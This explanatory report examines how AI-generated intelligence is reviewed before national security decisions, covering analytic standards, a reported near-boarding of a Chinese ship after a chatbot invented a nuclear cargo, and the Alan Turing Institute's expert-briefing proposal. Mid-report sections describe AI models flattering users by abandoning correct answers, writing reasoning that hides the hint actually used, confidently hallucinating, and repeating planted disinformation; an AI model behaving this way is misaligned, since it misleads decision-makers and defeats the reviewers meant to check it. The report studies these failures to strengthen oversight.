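# Expert briefings and human review before national security decisions that rely on AI-generated intelligence

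## What is AI-enriched intelligence, and who reviews it before a decision?

AI-enriched intelligence is intelligence produced partly or wholly by machine learning or generative AI, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Governments use intelligence when they consider military action, sanctions, diplomatic moves or emergency measures at home. Typically, a minister, senior official or commander receives a report partly shaped by an AI system, and someone must say how far to trust it. Human review is any check in which a person can question, correct or reject the AI's output before anyone acts on it.

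The definition of AI-enriched intelligence comes from *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study for the British government's intelligence assessors and for GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency. The study also refers to "load-bearing" decisions, and the term is useful for the intelligence behind them too. Intelligence is load-bearing if the decision would lose its justification without it. For example, a satellite count of tanks is load-bearing when nothing else suggests that an army has moved, but it carries little load when it adds detail to a case built on a dozen human sources.

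Decision-makers have always had to take much intelligence on trust. In *AI and Expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as a form of delegation in which leaders rely on a service to observe what they cannot and interpret what it finds. A policymaker cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, for example. AI adds a step, since the analyst now delegates some of the observation and interpretation to software.

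### From a question to a finished report

Agencies describe their work as an intelligence cycle with four stages. Tasking sets the question, collection gathers the material, analysis turns it into a judgement, and dissemination delivers the report to the people who will use it. To see where AI comes in, suppose a foreign minister must decide whether to impose sanctions on a state that seems to be massing troops near a neighbour's border.

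The minister's office asks whether the state means to attack. That question is too vague to answer well. The UK government's *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment* says analysts should refine a question with the customer, and here they might settle on whether troops will cross the border within thirty days. AI plays a small part at this stage. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces intelligence from satellite images and maps for the United States, plans to build a service that continuously suggests options to its staff for what to photograph next, according to its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*.

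During collection, satellites photograph railheads, and listening posts record radio traffic. Image recognition software marks vehicles in the photographs. Other models translate the recordings and match voices to known speakers.

AI has its widest range of uses in analysis. In the UK this stage is called all-source assessment, in which analysts weigh every available kind of information, secret and open, to reach a judgement. A triage tool ranks thousands of intercepts so that analysts first read those most likely to be relevant. A language model summarises the local press, and a statistical model compares this month's rail traffic with past years and predicts the next few weeks. Another model may draft paragraphs of the report. The analysts and officials interviewed by Hughes and colleagues valued triage because analysts only have time to read the sources that look most relevant. Some also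 wanted AI to produce arguments against a draft, or to estimate how accurate past judgements had been.

The report then goes to the minister. Hughes and colleagues wrote that AI enters the intelligence cycle at collection or analysis, which was a fair description in 2024. Since then, NGA has begun sending out some products that no person has handled at any stage, so AI is now used in dissemination too.

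These uses differ in how easily a person can check them. George Ellison's primer for analysts, *Understanding AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026), separates work that analysts could do themselves but AI speeds up from novel outputs that they could not have produced alone. A linguist can listen to an intercept again and correct the translation. But nobody can redo by hand a forecast that a model drew from ten million freight records, so reviewers have to rely on the model's past record or on a source that does not depend on the model.

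The intelligence cycle is a simplification, since its stages overlap in practice. *Spycraft and Intelligence in the AI Era* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, proposes replacing them with a system in which collection, analysis and dissemination run at the same time. Review would then have no natural place, because there would be no set moment when a report goes out.

### What agencies do with AI now

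In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, gave a rare public account of the agency's plans for AI. The agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time that year, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Ellis expects AI "coworkers" in the agency's analysis software to sort material, flag trends, compare drafts with the agency's professional standards and help to draft key judgements. He said that they would not do the analysts' thinking. Helping to draft key judgements seems slightly at odds with that assurance, because these judgements summarise the report at its start and are the part a busy reader is most likely to read.

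Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes the same report as the work of AI alone, and possibly the first of its kind. But NGA may well have done this earlier. In June 2025 its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said that the agency already circulated wholly machine-made products under a standard label, "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'* reports that the label shows whether a machine interpreted the image, sent out the product, or both. Whitworth wanted commanders, the defence secretary and the president to know this so that they could ask further questions. He also thought that a human may still need to double-check the model in targeting, warning of attack and safety of navigation.

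US intelligence agencies and the military already use AI on a large scale. NGA's image recognition system, Maven, had 20,000 active users across every US armed service and combatant command in May 2025, by Whitworth's count in Breaking Defense's *AI 'unchained'* (2025). A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the agencies to buy AI faster (Collins, *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*, 2026). In September the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, said it wanted AI to help analysts sift its data. Its cybersecurity chief said tasks that take days or weeks would go "much faster" (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, 2026).

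### Who writes assessments and who sets the standards

In the UK, the Joint Intelligence Organisation (JIO) writes all-source assessments for the prime minister, the National Security Council and senior officials. The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which brings together senior representatives from across government, reviews and endorses them. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), a post and a team inside the JIO, sets standards for more than 1,700 analysts across government. The National Security Secretariat instead supports the National Security Council, where ministers decide together, and runs the government's crisis meetings, known as COBR. According to the National Security Secretariat and Joint Intelligence Organisation, one official heads the JIO, chairs the JIC and leads the analysts' profession, and so oversees the drafting of assessments, their collective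 review and the standards for both.

In the US, the Director of National Intelligence oversees a community of 18 organisations. The Director's office (ODNI) must by law make someone responsible for the quality of finished intelligence, a duty it traces to the intelligence reform act of 2004. The military's combatant commands each run operations in one region or one field, such as cyberspace. They are among the heaviest users of AI-enriched intelligence, and their commanders make many of the urgent decisions.

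Both countries have written standards for sound assessments. Under the UK's eight Common Analytical Standards, which PHIA (2025) published in their current form, an assessment should be independent, clear, comprehensive, auditable, relevant, rigorous, objective and timely. Being auditable matters most for review. Analysts should keep a fully referenced version of each product, with notes giving the main evidence for each judgement and any evidence against it. They should also distinguish judgements based on information from those based only on assumption.

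The American counterpart is Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the office has amended since. Analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. It must also meet nine standards of tradecraft, the craft rules of the profession. Under these, analysts

- describe the quality of their sources and methods
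- explain their uncertainty
- keep information apart from assumption and judgement
- consider alternatives
- address what matters to the reader
- argue clearly
- explain any change from earlier judgements
- aim for accuracy, without dodging hard calls
- use visuals where they help

Each agency must run a programme that evaluates its products against these standards, and an ombuds hears analysts' complaints about bias or political pressure. Neither the British nor the American text mentions AI, which governments have covered in separate rules. Both texts still apply to AI-drafted paragraphs because they govern the product regardless of how it was written.

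### Probability and confidence

An assessment includes two separate statements of uncertainty, which readers easily confuse. Probability is how likely a statement is to be true or an event is to happen. Analytical confidence is how sound and stable the basis for that estimate is. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and anyone can give that estimate with high confidence. An analyst might also estimate a secretive leader's chance of ordering an attack at about 50%, but with low confidence, because one new intercept could change the estimate a lot.

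British analysts express probability using the Probability Yardstick, a scale of seven bands that matches set phrases to ranges of numbers. According to PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), they use a phrase instead of an exact figure because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and "55%" would look more precise than it is. Directive 203 also has seven bands, with two permitted sets of phrases.

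| UK phrase | UK range (approximate) | US phrases | US range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0% to 5% | Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to under 50% | Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Likely; probable | 55–80% |
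| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95% to under 100% | Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% |

The British and American scales differ slightly. An analyst who puts the chance of an attack at 42% would write "realistic possibility" in London and "unlikely" in Washington, and a minister might well react differently to the two. Unlike the American bands, the British ones have gaps between them, which push the analyst to commit to one side or the other.

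British analysts rate their confidence in a judgement as high, moderate or low, using an evaluation tool that covers the information base, the rigour of the analysis, and the complexity and volatility of the subject. A short statement accompanies the rating and explains where the remaining uncertainty comes from, what effect it has and, where possible, what would reduce it. In the border case, the report might call an attack highly likely but give that judgement low confidence, and the statement would explain that the estimate relies on vehicle counts from a single image model.

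American practice is looser. Directive 203 lists what analysts may base their confidence on, such as the quantity and quality of the sources and their own grasp of the topic, but it does not define high, moderate or low confidence. The National Intelligence University (NIU) found that agencies therefore use the term inconsistently. The directive does forbid analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. This is a sensible guard against phrases like "high confidence that an attack is likely", which many readers would take to mean that an attack is very likely.

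AI adds a third number, separate from the chance of an attack and the rating of the evidence for one. For example, an image classifier may attach a score of 0.87 to an object that it labels a tank. That score is the model's own figure for one label on one picture, so the analyst has to work out what it contributes to both judgments.

### Four points of review

Four sets of people can stop a bad AI output between the model and the decision, and each has a different view of it.

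The analyst who uses the AI's output is its closest reviewer. Hughes and colleagues hold that the body producing the assessment remains responsible for judging the model's error rates, and that analysts should expect to see where the model's training data came from and how it performs. Two common measures of performance are precision, the share of the model's detections that are right, and recall, the share of real cases that it finds. Suppose the image model marks 100 vehicles as tanks and 90 of them are. Its precision is 90%. If 120 tanks were really there, its recall is 75%. Given time, the analyst can open all 100 images and throw out the ten mistakes. But the analyst never sees the 30 tanks that the model missed, or the intercepts that a triage tool ranked too low for anyone to read. Checking everything by hand would use up the time that the AI saved. Many models are also opaque, so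 even a correct detection may come without a reason that the analyst can examine.

The draft then goes to editors, other analysts and, for the most important British assessments, the members of the JIC. They can spot a weak argument or an unsupported leap, and they may know of reporting from their own departments that contradicts the draft. But they usually see only the written text. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* argues that the hypotheses an analyst considered and the source biases the analyst weighed are not passed on with the document. British practice should be somewhat better, because the Common Analytical Standards call for a record of how analysts tested rival hypotheses. Under the standards, however, analysts "should" record the techniques they used and "may" refer to them in the product, so a draft can reach the committee with the AI's part in it noted only in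 the file.

In an expert briefing, as Hughes and colleagues proposed in 2024, specialists would brief the decision-maker shortly before the decision. They can explain what the model did, how it performed in tests and what it cannot show. They understand the system better than anyone else in the room, but they may know much less about the rest of the case, such as whether the human source who seems to confirm the vehicle counts is reliable, or whether the state masses troops on that border every spring.

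The decision-maker's own questioning comes last. The minister knows what harm the decision would do if the report proved wrong, and which of its judgements the decision rests on, but sees less of the evidence than anyone else in the chain. Hughes and colleagues found that technical detail shrinks at each stage of the cycle until one overall expression of uncertainty remains, and busy readers are expected to take the confidence rating at face value. Most of the people they consulted thought that a final report need only state that AI had played a part. Where the part was peripheral, the researchers saw a case for leaving it out, since the extra detail could overload the reader. NGA's label goes further and shows which steps a machine performed. With that information, the minister in the border case could ask whether "highly likely" would still hold if the vehicle counts were wrong, though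 only the analysts could answer.

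## Why can the usual checks fail when AI helps produce a report?

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false report that an intelligence analyst had produced with AI. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Schuler (2026) describes the sequence of events in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. The analyst, who worked for Special Operations Command, asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard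 intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

Officials took a closer look at the report "only just before the planned operation", according to CNN's wording, reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air. The officials discovered that AI had helped to generate the report and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong, and the military called the operation off. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war".

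The account comes from four anonymous people, only two of whom described the boarding party. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. A commercial chatbot with access to secret intercepts would be a serious security breach, so a government system seems more likely. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", so the difference may not matter much.

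The Pentagon did not answer CNN. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, did not immediately reply to the news agency AFP, whose story The Straits Times published as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). A defence official told Ornedo (2026), in *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operational planning, which neither confirms nor denies the story. No congressional inquiry into it appears to be on the public record. The talk of war is one person's opinion. Boarding the ship would surely have caused a diplomatic crisis, but nobody can know what China would have done.

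### Which checks failed

The analyst was the closest reviewer and missed the mistake, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. The analyst had asked about reporting on one ship's manifest, so a person could probably have redone the AI's work by reading that reporting.

The published accounts mention no editor or second analyst, so it is unclear whether nobody reviewed the draft or the reviewers saw only the polished text. Schuler notes that the familiar format apparently made the analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Commanders treated it as accurate and began to plan. They do not seem to have known that AI was involved, since officials discovered this only when they investigated. With a label like the one NGA puts on its machine-made products, the commanders would have known from the start.

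Only the last check worked, when officials went back from the finished report to its source material. None of the accounts explains why they did so. If a rule required them to recheck the intelligence behind a boarding before it went ahead, the system worked, though very late, but if they did it because one officer happened to feel uneasy, the outcome was partly luck. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits the discovery to an analyst at Special Operations Command, but in CNN's own wording, officials looked into that analyst's report.

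CNN's sources also said that comparable errors had happened before. The frequency of such failures is hard to estimate from these stories, because the known errors are mostly ones that somebody caught. If the boarding party had found ordinary cargo, the military might have blamed a bad tip and never traced the mistake to a chatbot. The military also has no common standard for verifying AI-generated information.

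### Fluent answers

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. It is trained to produce text that resembles human writing, and a false sentence about a ship's cargo can resemble human writing as well as a true one. Researchers call such confident false statements hallucinations.

Errors in AI-generated reports are hard to spot because reviewers often rely on how a report reads. A human source who hesitates or a transcript with gaps gives the analyst a reason for doubt, but a model's prose is equally smooth whether it has ten good documents behind it or none. A model that has learned the house style may also write that something is "highly likely". That phrase has a fixed meaning in a British assessment, but the model may use it only because it usually appears in such sentences.

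Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), attribute hallucination partly to the way developers test their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns none, so a model scores better by always guessing. The researchers propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. The deduction is three points at a threshold of 75% and nine at 90%. Guessing then improves the model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above the threshold. This scoring suits intelligence work because a false report of a nuclear cargo can do far more harm than no answer.

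The same paper explains why models are especially likely to get rare facts wrong. A model can learn spelling from millions of examples, but it may have seen an obscure person's birthday only once or never, and it can't work out the date from a pattern. Much of what intelligence agencies want to know is of this kind. Documents help because a model given the manifest doesn't have to rely on memory, but it can still misread them or fill a gap with a plausible guess.

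### Does a model know when it is wrong?

Errors would matter less if models reliably flagged them. Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and the share of its statements that prove correct. To measure it, a tester takes all the answers a model gave with, say, 80% confidence and counts how many were right. The model is well calibrated if that share is close to 80% and the shares at other confidence levels match as closely. A weak model can be well calibrated if its stated confidence is as low as its accuracy.

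Good calibration is possible in principle. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the model's confidence on a multiple-choice exam closely matched its accuracy after the first stage of training, in which it learned to predict text. Later training to make it a helpful assistant weakened this match.

In tests from 2025, two OpenAI models differed greatly in how often they declined to answer. OpenAI reported that on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini declined only 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The later GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. An analyst who received an answer from o4-mini would have had about a one in four chance that it was correct, compared with nearly one in two for the newer model, even though o4-mini got slightly more questions right overall.

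Newer models are not always more likely to decline questions they cannot answer correctly. In November 2025, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis released AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 questions that deducts a point for each wrong answer. Only three of the models in the original study scored above zero, so the rest gave more wrong answers than right ones. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released the same month, answered about 53% of the questions correctly, more than its rivals. But when it did not have the right answer, it gave a wrong one 88% of the time instead of declining.

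These figures overstate the error rate an analyst would see in daily work, because both tests use deliberately hard questions and the models could not look anything up. Models have also improved since then. The Maritime Executive notes that recent frontier models make up results less often, although they still err. But a lower error rate can make review harder, because a reviewer who has seen two hundred good answers in a row is likely to read the next one less carefully. This is part of what psychologists call automation bias.

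When analysts are looking for something rare, even a small error rate can make most alerts false. Suppose that one ship in 10,000 carries nuclear components, and that a model flags 90% of such ships and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If it screens 10,000 ships, it will raise about 100 false alarms and probably find the one real cargo. Each flagged ship has less than a 1% chance of carrying nuclear components, even though the model labels 99% of harmless ships correctly. The odds would be better if analysts already had good reason to suspect the ship. Still, the more surprising and alarming an output is, the more checking it needs, and in a war people act fastest on alarming reports.

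### Mixed sources and hidden reasoning

Intelligence services have long graded their material. Under the Admiralty system, which NATO forces use, analysts rate the reliability of a source from A to F and the credibility of its information from 1 to 6. An intercept might be graded B2, meaning that the source is usually reliable and the information is probably true. An anonymous post on a shipping forum might be graded F6, because nobody can judge its source or its content. When a chatbot merges the two into a single sentence, the grades usually disappear. The reader then cannot tell whether the intercept mentioned nuclear components or only confirmed the ship's position, with the components mentioned only in the forum post.

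Citations help only if they are right. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC asked journalists from 22 public broadcasters to assess how four popular assistants answered questions about the news. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attribution, appeared in 31%, and major inaccuracies, including outdated information, appeared in 20%. The assistants were consumer versions from mid-2025, and a system built around an agency's own files may do better. But the task resembled the Chinese ship query because the assistant had to find several sources and combine them into one answer.

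Hostile states can also plant material for models to find. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on false stories from a Russian network called Pravda and found that the chatbots repeated the stories 33% of the time. Later that year, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, by Alyukov and colleagues, disputed the scale of the problem. In that paper's test, only 5% of answers repeated disinformation, and chatbots cited the network mostly on topics that reliable outlets had barely covered. Even if the paper is right, intelligence analysts have some cause for worry, because they often ask about obscure matters such as one vessel's last three ports.

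A reviewer might ask the model to explain how it reached its answer. The explanation may be useful, but it can leave out what actually influenced the result. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, tested this by adding hints about the answer to test questions. In cases where the model had evidently used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Under British standards, assessments should be auditable, and an analyst could easily file such reasoning as the audit record, which would look complete even if the model had left out the decisive step.

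### Errors that travel

AI-enriched intelligence often passes through several models in a row. In the border case from the previous section, one model might transcribe an intercepted call, another translate it, a third match the voice to a known officer and a fourth summarise the result. If each is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all four will be right only about 81% of the time. The last model receives a clean sentence naming the officer, with no sign that the voice match was uncertain. Similarly, the AI that formatted the report on the Chinese ship could not test the claim about the cargo by tidying it.

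An error repeated across reports can also look like corroboration, which is support from a source that does not depend on the output being checked. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a ship carries illicit cargo, then receives a report that is four times as likely to appear if the cargo is illicit as if it is not. The odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1, so the probability is now 50%. A second, independent report of the same strength would raise it to 80%. But if the second report is another team's summary of the first, or comes from the same model processing the same intercept, the probability should stay at 50%. Two finished reports from different offices may look independent to a minister even when both rest on the same mistake. This could happen before AI, but a shared model makes it more likely, because offices that have never spoken to each other can make the same error.

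A model also performs worse when conditions differ from those in its training data. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Tucker, 2021) describes an experimental system that the US Air Force trained to find a missile in images taken by one sensor at an oblique angle. The Air Force then gave the system images of several missiles taken by another sensor from almost directly overhead. The system was right perhaps 25% of the time, while its own confidence was about 90%.

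Snow can have a similar effect on a system in regular use. Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that Maven, the American image recognition system, correctly identified tanks about 60% of the time in one army corps's experience, and less than 30% in snow. Soldiers managed 84%. Maven has probably improved since, but the drop in snow shows why a single overall accuracy score may be of little use to a reviewer. If the troops in the border case moved in January, the minister would want to know how accurate the system is in snow.

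Language models can also be out of date, because their training data ends on a certain date and ships later change names, owners and flags. A model may link a vessel to a company that sold it a year ago unless it checks a current register. An enemy can also change its methods once it learns what the software looks for, and earlier test results then no longer show how well the software works against that enemy.

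### Caveats that disappear

Every summary leaves something out, and qualifications are easy to cut. Peters and Chin-Yee compared ten language models' summaries of scientific papers with the originals in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025). A typical error was turning a finding about the patients in one trial into a claim about patients in general. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to contain such broad generalisations, and asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made these more likely. An official who adds "be accurate" to a request may therefore get a more sweeping summary and trust it more.

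An intelligence report could lose its caveats over successive edits because each editor sees only a small change. "One intercept of uncertain reliability suggests that the cargo may include dual-use parts" might become "intercepts indicate dual-use parts" in a summary and "nuclear components" in a headline.

The British government's case for invading Iraq in 2003 shows that people can make uncertain intelligence sound certain without AI. In March 2002, the Joint Intelligence Committee described its intelligence on Iraq's weapons programmes as "sporadic and patchy". In September, the government published a dossier on those weapons, and the prime minister, Tony Blair, told Parliament that the intelligence picture was "extensive, detailed and authoritative".

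Lord Butler's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) found that the dossier did not clearly convey the committee's warnings about the limits of its intelligence, and called this a serious weakness. The dossier also stated that Iraq could use some chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. The intelligence behind the claim seemed to concern short-range battlefield weapons, but the dossier did not explain that, and many readers imagined long-range missiles. Butler concluded that the committee should not have included the claim without stating what it was thought to refer to. After the war, new checks cast doubt on a high proportion of the human sources.

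The Chilcot Inquiry (2016) into Britain's part in the Iraq War found that the government had presented its judgements about Iraq's weapons with unjustified certainty. Tony Blair claimed in his foreword to the government's dossier that the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. Chilcot held that the Joint Intelligence Committee should have told Blair that the intelligence had not established this. He also found that neither the committee nor policymakers had examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had such weapons.

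One episode in Chilcot's report resembles an AI hallucination. In September 2002 MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, circulated reports from a new source who described chemical agents in glass containers. Within weeks, people who had seen the reporting pointed out that chemical munitions do not usually contain glass, and that the Hollywood film *The Rock* had wrongly shown nerve agents in glass beads. The source may well have taken this vivid, plausible detail from popular culture, as a language model might. MI6 formally withdrew the reporting only in July 2003, after the invasion. Butler also found that MI6 had withheld one important report from the defence intelligence experts best placed to question it.

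The Iraq case suggests that AI did not create these problems, but the remedies used then may work less well when AI helps produce a report. The Joint Intelligence Committee's original assessments kept most of their caveats, so the inquiries could compare them with the dossier to find what was missing, and could question the people responsible. When a model shortens a report, no one decides to remove a particular warning, and unless the agency saves each version, there may be nothing to compare. The reforms after the Butler review, including the creation of the post of Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, assumed that a person writes each sentence and knows why it is there.

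### How AI can reinforce a mistaken belief

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to discount the rest. A chatbot can strengthen this bias when people ask it leading questions. An analyst who asks "What evidence suggests that this ship is carrying nuclear components?" is asking for one side of the case, and the model will usually supply it. "What is on the manifest?" is a more open question. None of the published accounts quotes the analyst's question about the Chinese ship. But Iran's nuclear programme had worried American officials for more than two decades, so during a war with Iran a nuclear explanation for an unclear cargo would have come easily to mind.

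Models also tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) measured this by disputing three leading chatbots' answers to mathematical and medical questions. In about 58% of cases the chatbot changed its answer to suit the user. Often this corrected a wrong answer, but in about 15% of all cases the chatbot ended up with a wrong one. An analyst who disputes an unwelcome finding may therefore talk the model out of a correct answer, and then mistake its agreement for independent support.

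Anchoring affects the people who read the output later. It is the pull that a first number or idea has on later estimates, even when it deserves no weight. In the classic demonstration, reported in Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), subjects watched a wheel of fortune spin and then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. An AI draft that opens with "nuclear components" is a much more relevant anchor than a number on a wheel. Reviewers will tend to ask whether the evidence is good enough for that conclusion, when they might otherwise have started by asking what the cargo was.

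An analyst who writes down a judgement before reading the AI's answer has something to compare it with, but this takes time that the AI was supposed to save. Hughes and colleagues' interviewees suggested using AI to argue against a draft. This could help against both biases, as long as someone asks for the counter-argument before the analyst has settled on a conclusion.

### The case for using AI anyway

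Human analysts also make mistakes and cannot fully explain their own judgements. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked for their reasons, they talked about the quality of the stockings, and nobody volunteered that position had influenced the choice. Chen and colleagues similarly found that models can use a hint without mentioning it. A rule barring judgements whose origins nobody can fully explain would exclude much expert intuition.

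A fairer test is to compare track records, and some human analysts have good ones. In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), Mandel and Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts were well calibrated, and when they erred, they were mostly underconfident. That is a demanding standard for an AI system, but the forecasts came from a single unit with its own methods, so the result may not hold for analysts everywhere.

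Mistakes also vary more among people than among copies of one AI model. If ten analysts read the same manifest, one may misread it and another may object, but copies of one model are likely to misread it in the same way. These shared mistakes matter more as the tools spread. The Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil, has about half a million "power users", according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026).

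Refusing to use AI also carries risks. On 10 September 2001 the National Security Agency intercepted two messages in Arabic that seemed to refer to something happening the next day. Linguists translated them on 12 September, the day after the attacks on New York and Washington. The messages gave no place or method, so a faster translation would probably not have stopped the hijackers. But a backlog can leave important messages unread, and modern software could translate these two in seconds. The Jerusalem Post reports that American officials think AI can speed up battlefield decisions, and that the US must not fall behind in case it one day has to fight China.

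Better use of data might have saved lives in the war with Iran, where a missile strike on an Iranian school in late February 2026 killed an estimated 120 children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that investigators found two central failures. The military missed an intelligence analyst's note, and its systems did not share data with each other. Air Force Times reports that, according to people briefed on the preliminary findings, Central Command had drawn up the coordinates from outdated intelligence that did not show the school. A system that searched every file for conflicts with the target list might have found the note. But the military was already using AI to select targets on a large scale, and that did not bring the note to anyone's attention.

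These drawbacks are a strong reason to let AI search, translate and raise alarms, but a weaker reason to act on an alarm before anyone has checked it. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), a report in the Chinese state-run Global Times, describes a similar view from Shen Yi, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai. He accepted that AI can shorten analysis and improve the identification of targets, but saw danger in putting speed ahead of verification. If the analyst had treated the chatbot's answer about the Chinese ship as a lead, the obvious next step would have been to read the manifest reporting and ask a cargo specialist about it. If the cargo had been nuclear, these checks would have delayed the military, and how much delay was acceptable would have depended on where the ship was heading.

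## What did the Alan Turing Institute propose, and on what evidence?

In April 2024, two years before American forces prepared to board the Chinese ship, Hughes and three colleagues proposed expert briefings as a planned check at the same late point. Their proposal appeared in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, published by the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI.

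The JIO and GCHQ commissioned the study to find out how analysts should communicate AI-enriched intelligence to decision-makers, so the researchers largely assumed that agencies would use AI. They even argued that leaving out a useful AI tool would breach the British standard that an assessment be comprehensive. Both bodies had a stake in the answer, since the JIO writes the assessments and GCHQ was already using AI. But their backing gave the researchers access to senior officials whom outsiders rarely get to study.

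### How the researchers worked

Between June 2023 and January 2024, the researchers reviewed the literature on trust in AI and held interviews and focus groups with 30 intelligence analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They also ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials from across government discussed how they would respond to an invented crisis.

The crisis concerned election security. The officials received assessments supposedly based on a classifier, a machine learning system that sorts items into categories. A classifier could, for instance, label social media accounts as genuine or as part of a foreign campaign. The researchers had made up the system and its outputs, though such a system was technically plausible. They wanted to see how much technical detail officials needed before they would trust a report enough to act on it.

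The study covers strategic decisions, which significantly affect national security and are usually made by ministers and the most senior civil servants. The researchers left out operational and tactical decisions, such as whether to board a particular ship. They also left out AI-enriched intelligence from allies, the use of AI-enriched intelligence to justify investigations or warrants, and hostile tampering with AI systems. The omission of allied intelligence is a large gap, because Britain receives a great deal of American intelligence and the US agency NGA already distributes products that no person has handled.

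### What the officials wanted

The officials questioned the AI-enriched intelligence much harder than they usually question other sources. All of them were uneasy about models that nobody could interpret, and they asked for corroboration that a person could follow, from open or secret sources. Without it, they would use the AI's findings to start an investigation or guide the search for more information, but not to justify high-stakes action. Hughes and colleagues agreed that using an opaque system as the sole basis for a strategic decision would be hard to reconcile with British standards of rigour and transparency.

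The officials had more confidence in AI's ability to detect events than in its ability to explain their causes. In the border case, they might accept that 400 vehicles had arrived at a railhead, but not a model's conclusion that the president had sent them there to prepare an invasion. This preference is reasonable because a second satellite image can show whether the vehicles are there, while a leader's motives are much harder to check. *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025), a later report by the centre (CETaS) and an American think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), also lists modelling individuals' decisions as a challenge for analysts who use AI. But the preference offers little protection against hallucinations. The chatbot's false claim about the Chinese ship's cargo was the kind of factual claim these officials were readier to believe.

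The participants' knowledge of AI varied widely. A minority asked about the system's past use, technical evaluation and training. Those with technical knowledge led the conversation, leaving the others out of parts of it. One official admitted to knowing very little about AI and said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." In a real meeting, that person might know the most about the country concerned, and the group would lose that expertise.

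A technical expert attended the exercise, and the officials considered the expert essential for answering their questions. They also wanted expert briefings before such meetings. One said they could not make a policy decision on AI-enriched reporting "without prior expert discussion and assurance about the model". The briefing proposal is based mainly on these remarks.

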